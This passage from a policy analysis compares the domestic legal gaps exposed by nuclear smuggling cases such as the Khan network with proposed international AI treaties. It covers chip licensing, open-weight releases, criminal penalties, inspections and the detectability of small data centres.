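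The nuclear cases leave little doubt that expertise moves with people. Khan took his experience to Pakistan along with the designs, and Lerch went there to give technical advice. Evidence from AI is more mixed. In 2025, researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 people who had written papers for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. About a quarter had studied or worked in the United States, but more than half had never left China for study or work. Tighter American rules on staff might have slowed DeepSeek, but it would still have had most of its researchers.

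The number of researchers relevant to the most advanced AI is fairly small. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, although figures range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. His informal guess is that making such research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. That seems plausible for large companies, which have lawyers and investors to consider, but less so for a state programme, whose government would protect its researchers.

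Those who continued would need little equipment at first. Scher cites an earlier analysis of the methods used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody could reliably detect every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher who leaves with a promising method still needs a large data centre to show that it works at that scale.

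The difference between expertise and weights may also shrink. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research on AI within several years. A company that copied the weights of such a system would get its research expertise too, and laws on employment and visas would not apply.

### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Theft law does not apply, because the owner has given permission, and American export rules generally exclude published software. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls on technology make a similar exception for information already in the public domain. But governments can classify nuclear designs before anyone publishes them, and most states have no such power over a commercial AI model.

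Supporters of restrictions argue that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model on its own servers can block certain requests or shut the model down, but it can do neither once others have the weights. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with further training, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, releasing its weights would make that help available to every buyer export controls are meant to exclude.

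Opponents of restrictions reply that open weights let outside researchers examine a model and let hospitals or small firms use one without sending their data to a large company. They also doubt that a national ban would achieve much while developers elsewhere continue to publish. An American ban would not bind DeepSeek, for example, which has released its main models openly. In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks. Models have become far more capable since then, so its conclusion is weak evidence about the strongest ones today.

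A ban would also raise free speech questions in the United States. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The government could not keep such information out of print even though American law already treated it as secret, a status the law does not give model weights.

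The case for restricting publication is therefore strongest when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability that no published model offers. A government would have to require the tests before release, because afterwards it could only punish the developer. Banning the publication of weaker models would do considerable harm to researchers and small firms and do little to keep dangerous abilities from anyone. Even for the most dangerous models, a ban in one country would only delay the spread until a developer elsewhere published a comparable model.

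## What would an AI treaty have to require of domestic law?

Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI in every country that joined. The history of the Khan network suggests that each party's own law would have to license powerful AI hardware, punish people who hold or sell it illegally, and let foreign prosecutors obtain evidence. The most detailed proposal has thorough rules on permission to own and use chips, but it requires penalties only for forbidden research, not for chip violations, and does not oblige parties to help foreign prosecutors.

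### Who would license the chips?

The proposals borrow heavily from arms control. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took principles from the NPT and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, follows the NPT more closely. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", parties could export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the safeguards of a new international AI agency.

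This condition would require more of national law than Article III.2 of the NPT did. Libya and Iran could satisfy that article by accepting safeguards on their nuclear material, whatever their laws said about private firms. To qualify under Belfield's plan, a country would have to regulate its AI developers to the agency's standard and track its advanced chips. Developers would notify their government before very large training runs, and might later need its approval. Sellers would record every transfer of a chip, and if one went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

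*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts more weight on export controls and deterrence. It calls for governments to "reliably know the location of AI chips" and stop chips from being smuggled to terrorists and small pariah states. Licensing officers would do much the same job as they did with centrifuge parts, but governments would also verify that owners had taken obsolete chips out of use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to restrain dangerous projects among the great powers.

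In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "compute pause button" that would combine export controls, production limits, licences and identity checks on buyers with limits built into the chips. They compare it to income tax, which employers withhold from wages and the tax office can also collect later. A built-in limit resembles withholding because it would block a forbidden training run before it happened. If it worked, what the exporter had known would matter less, but Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready.

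*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty of 15 articles, intended to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until they can do so safely. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine. Runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre.

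Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners would need permission from an international technical body to move chips. That body would normally approve sales between treaty members and reject sales to other countries. A national licensing office would therefore make few of the decisions itself. Its main job would be to find out what companies owned and report it accurately.

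### Who would make breaches a crime?

Article IX of the draft, which covers research, requires each party to have an agency that can impose penalties "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and heavy enough to deter. Each party also "enacts or amends legal statutes as necessary" to do this. In his 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions, Scher says that the draft does not specify enforcement in detail and that penalties could plausibly include prison. Governments could choose the kind of penalty, but Article IX would require them to have one.

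The articles on chips contain no such clause. Under Article V, each party "ensures" that large sets of chips are in declared facilities. Article VI provides that "No Party sells or transfers AI chips" without authorisation. Like the NPT's rule on exports, these sentences bind governments. A government could respond with a strict criminal law, or it could set a small fine and say it had done its best when a company broke the rule. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1998 American statute that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private companies, so they evidently expect legislation, but their text does not require it.

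The draft is much more explicit about what may happen to a state. Other parties could impose sanctions, demand that it give up hardware and, as a last resort, attack its data centres. It would be strange for a treaty to authorise such an attack without settling whether the data centre's owner had committed a crime.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains the clause that the draft lacks. Each party must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the convention forbids states to do. The law must also cover the party's citizens abroad, and the parties must give one another legal assistance. Resolution 1540, by contrast, lets governments choose civil penalties.

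Even this clause has not produced complete laws everywhere. The convention took effect in 1997, and by the early 2020s roughly 120 of its 193 parties, or about 62 per cent, had reported laws covering all the measures its supervisory organisation treats as basic. By comparison, 38 per cent of the countries and territories in the Peddling Peril Index had comprehensive export laws. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things, but an explicit duty to pass criminal law probably helps.

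Parties to an AI treaty could not take 25 years to pass those laws. The draft gives them 120 days to find their large sets of chips, register them and bring them into declared facilities. Malaysia took six years to pass an export control act after the police cleared SCOPE. One solution would be to combine the Chemical Weapons Convention's penal clause with Belfield's condition on imports, so that a country could buy advanced chips only once the required criminal law was in force.

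National laws would also have to keep up with changing limits. In an emergency, the head of the draft's technical body could immediately lower the calculation limit for up to 30 days, and the United States and China could then make the change permanent. A company charged under an AI treaty would surely question whether its government had validly adopted the new limit. A similar doubt weakened the German case against NTG. Parliaments would need to decide in advance how and when a new limit became binding on private firms.

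### Who would inspect and collect evidence?

The draft provides for continuous checks at declared sites by resident inspectors, cameras or other means. It also allows challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites, where a government must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The United States and China would both have to agree to each challenge inspection, and no country would have to accept more than 20 a year. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to request short-notice inspections that a government may not refuse, but according to Scher, none has yet used it. Governments may be reluctant to accuse one another openly, so a treaty should not depend on challenge inspections to find small workshops.

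Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, and several would require changes to national law. One is an international search warrant, approved by a judge the host country has accepted. This is partly meant to prevent local officials from warning the suspect or being too lenient. An outside judge would have been useful in Malaysia, where the police had to investigate a company controlled by the prime minister's son. But a country's courts would have to recognise the warrant, and some constitutions might not allow that.

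Another method would have several employees from different parts of an AI company regularly sign statements that the company was doing no forbidden research. Scher takes the idea from an American law that makes executives certify their companies' accounts and sets criminal penalties for false statements. He considers the method cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. It could still help prosecutors, who might find it easier to prove that a statement was false than to prove what someone intended to do with a research project. Singapore's fraud charges over AI servers have a similar advantage.

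The draft also protects informants. It makes confidentiality agreements unenforceable against people who report violations, forbids retaliation, and requires parties to offer informants and their families asylum. Frits Veerman, who lost his job after reporting Khan, had no such protection. These protections would also need domestic law, since a dismissed employee would have to go to a national court to get his job back.

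### A firm that builds undeclared servers

Suppose a country has joined a treaty worded like the draft by Scher and colleagues. A local firm accepts a foreign trading company's order for 40 servers and builds them from processors marketed for other purposes and from ordinary memory, circuit boards and cables, none of which is on a control list. Each server has the computing power of four H100s, so the fifth one takes the firm over the limit of 16. The full order amounts to 160, and the firm declares none of it.

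The table puts the six questions about national law to this case.

| Question | Position under the draft | Clause that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Is the item listed? | Probably. "AI chips" may include hardware that people can adapt for AI, but an annex must settle the definition | Define controlled hardware by its computing power |
| Is there a catch-all? | Only for other advanced chips going outside the treaty | Require a licence for any computing hardware if the seller has reason to suspect an undeclared use |
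| Does the law reach brokering, transit and acts abroad? | International transfers need approval; brokers are not mentioned | Prohibit arranging an unapproved transfer, including by citizens abroad |
| What must the prosecutor prove about knowledge? | Nothing stated for chips | Make failure to declare an offence in itself, with heavier penalties for deliberate breaches |
| What is the maximum penalty? | Nothing stated for chips | Extend Article IX to chips and add confiscation |
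| Who would detect the breach? | Inspectors, informants and foreign intelligence | Make suppliers report unusual orders, and let a national agency search unregistered workshops |

The answer to the catch-all question depends on where the buyer is. If the buyer is outside the treaty, Article VI restricts even advanced chips that are not for AI, whatever the seller knows about the buyer. The draft does not restrict trade in those chips between parties. A trading company in a party state could therefore buy them and pass them on to a buyer outside the treaty, as Dubai companies did with goods for Khan, unless the annex treated them as AI chips or the exporter had to ask where the servers containing them were going.

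Under Article II, the parties are to assume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits is aiming for superintelligence. Governments could use this presumption in a dispute with one another, but a criminal court would probably still require proof of a defendant's intent. The presumption also applies to developing AI, and the firm has only built servers.

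An offence of failing to declare would be much easier to prove. The prosecutor would need to show only how powerful the servers were and that the firm had not registered them. Under a similar rule for centrifuge parts, SCOPE's managers could have been liable even if they thought the parts were for the oil industry. That would have been harsh, because they might have been unable to recognise the parts. Server builders can work out a machine's computing power from its components, so it is fairer to expect them to know when they have passed the limit. A fine and the loss of the servers would be enough for a careless firm, with prison for managers who hid them.

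Detection would be harder because the draft's monitoring follows AI chips from the factory, and these processors left the factory as other products. The draft requires parties to make only "reasonable efforts" to watch for sales that could add up to a large set of AI chips. The first warning would probably come from a supplier or an employee, as in the NTG case.

The six questions also leave out evidence held abroad, the problem that most weakened the case against Lerch. Police could seize the servers and the firm's accounts, but the proof of who ordered the servers might be in the buyer's country or in American intelligence files. The draft requires the technical body to share everything it learns with the United States and China, but gives prosecutors in other countries no right to that material.

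The legal assistance clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a good starting point. A stronger version would set a deadline for answering requests and require inspectors to testify about what they found. Intelligence agencies would still refuse to expose their sources, but a tip could lead to an inspection that produced its own evidence, as the lead from Libya did at Tradefin.

### Are AI chips easier to police than centrifuge parts?

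Advanced chips are easier to monitor at the factory than centrifuge parts were. No government could have found all the machine shops able to make a centrifuge casing, let alone put inspectors in them. Belfield points out that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Belfield thinks a chip registry could begin with reports from six companies.

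Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they use a lot of power and give off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. The draft's limit is 16, so the treaty would depend on sales records, informants and ordinary police work to find data centres that exceed the limit but are too small for satellites to find reliably.

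A data centre in that range could break the rules quickly. By their calculation, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 calculations. At the same efficiency, 1,000 would need about 12 days, whereas Tradefin needed years to build and test Libya's piping. Crossing the limit would not by itself produce a dangerous system, since developers had already trained dozens of models beyond it by 2025. But an inquiry as slow as the Khan investigations would come long after the training had finished.

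The computing power a developer needs is also falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a project that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 370, and satellites might well miss it. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. The falling need for computing power is their main reason for proposing limits on research as well as chips, though they dislike the idea. Research limits would be harder to enforce than chip limits, but without them the chip limits would soon be too high.

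Chips go out of date faster than centrifuges. Khan could sell Iran machines that Pakistan had retired, but Belfield notes that companies must keep buying new chips to remain competitive, so cutting off supplies hurts them within a few years. A successful treaty would make such cutoffs less effective, because the draft also bans research into better chips. If chips stopped improving, old and smuggled ones would keep their value for longer.

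Copying also limits what a treaty could achieve. The draft accepts that people will keep using large models whose weights are already public, and restricts only how much further training those models may receive.

Commercial demand creates problems that the nuclear treaties largely avoided. Few private companies wanted an enrichment plant, but thousands want AI chips, so an illegal order is easier to hide among legal ones. Companies will also resist inspection. Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons, because it feared losing trade secrets. But the chemical industry accepted inspections at about the same time, so commercial opposition need not prevent them. The draft tries to reduce that opposition by letting owners keep their chips and use them for permitted work.

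Governments may also object. Under the draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty without any other party's consent. Belfield admits that his own agreement could be criticized, as the NPT often is, for dividing countries into those allowed a dangerous technology and those denied it. A country that resented this division, as Malaysia did with the NSG, might sign an AI treaty to keep its supply of chips, pass the required law, and then do little to enforce it against its own firms.

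A treaty could therefore probably police chip factories and the largest data centres better than any government policed centrifuge workshops. With smaller data centres, it would face the difficulty South Africa had with Tradefin, whose owner never applied for the permit the law required.
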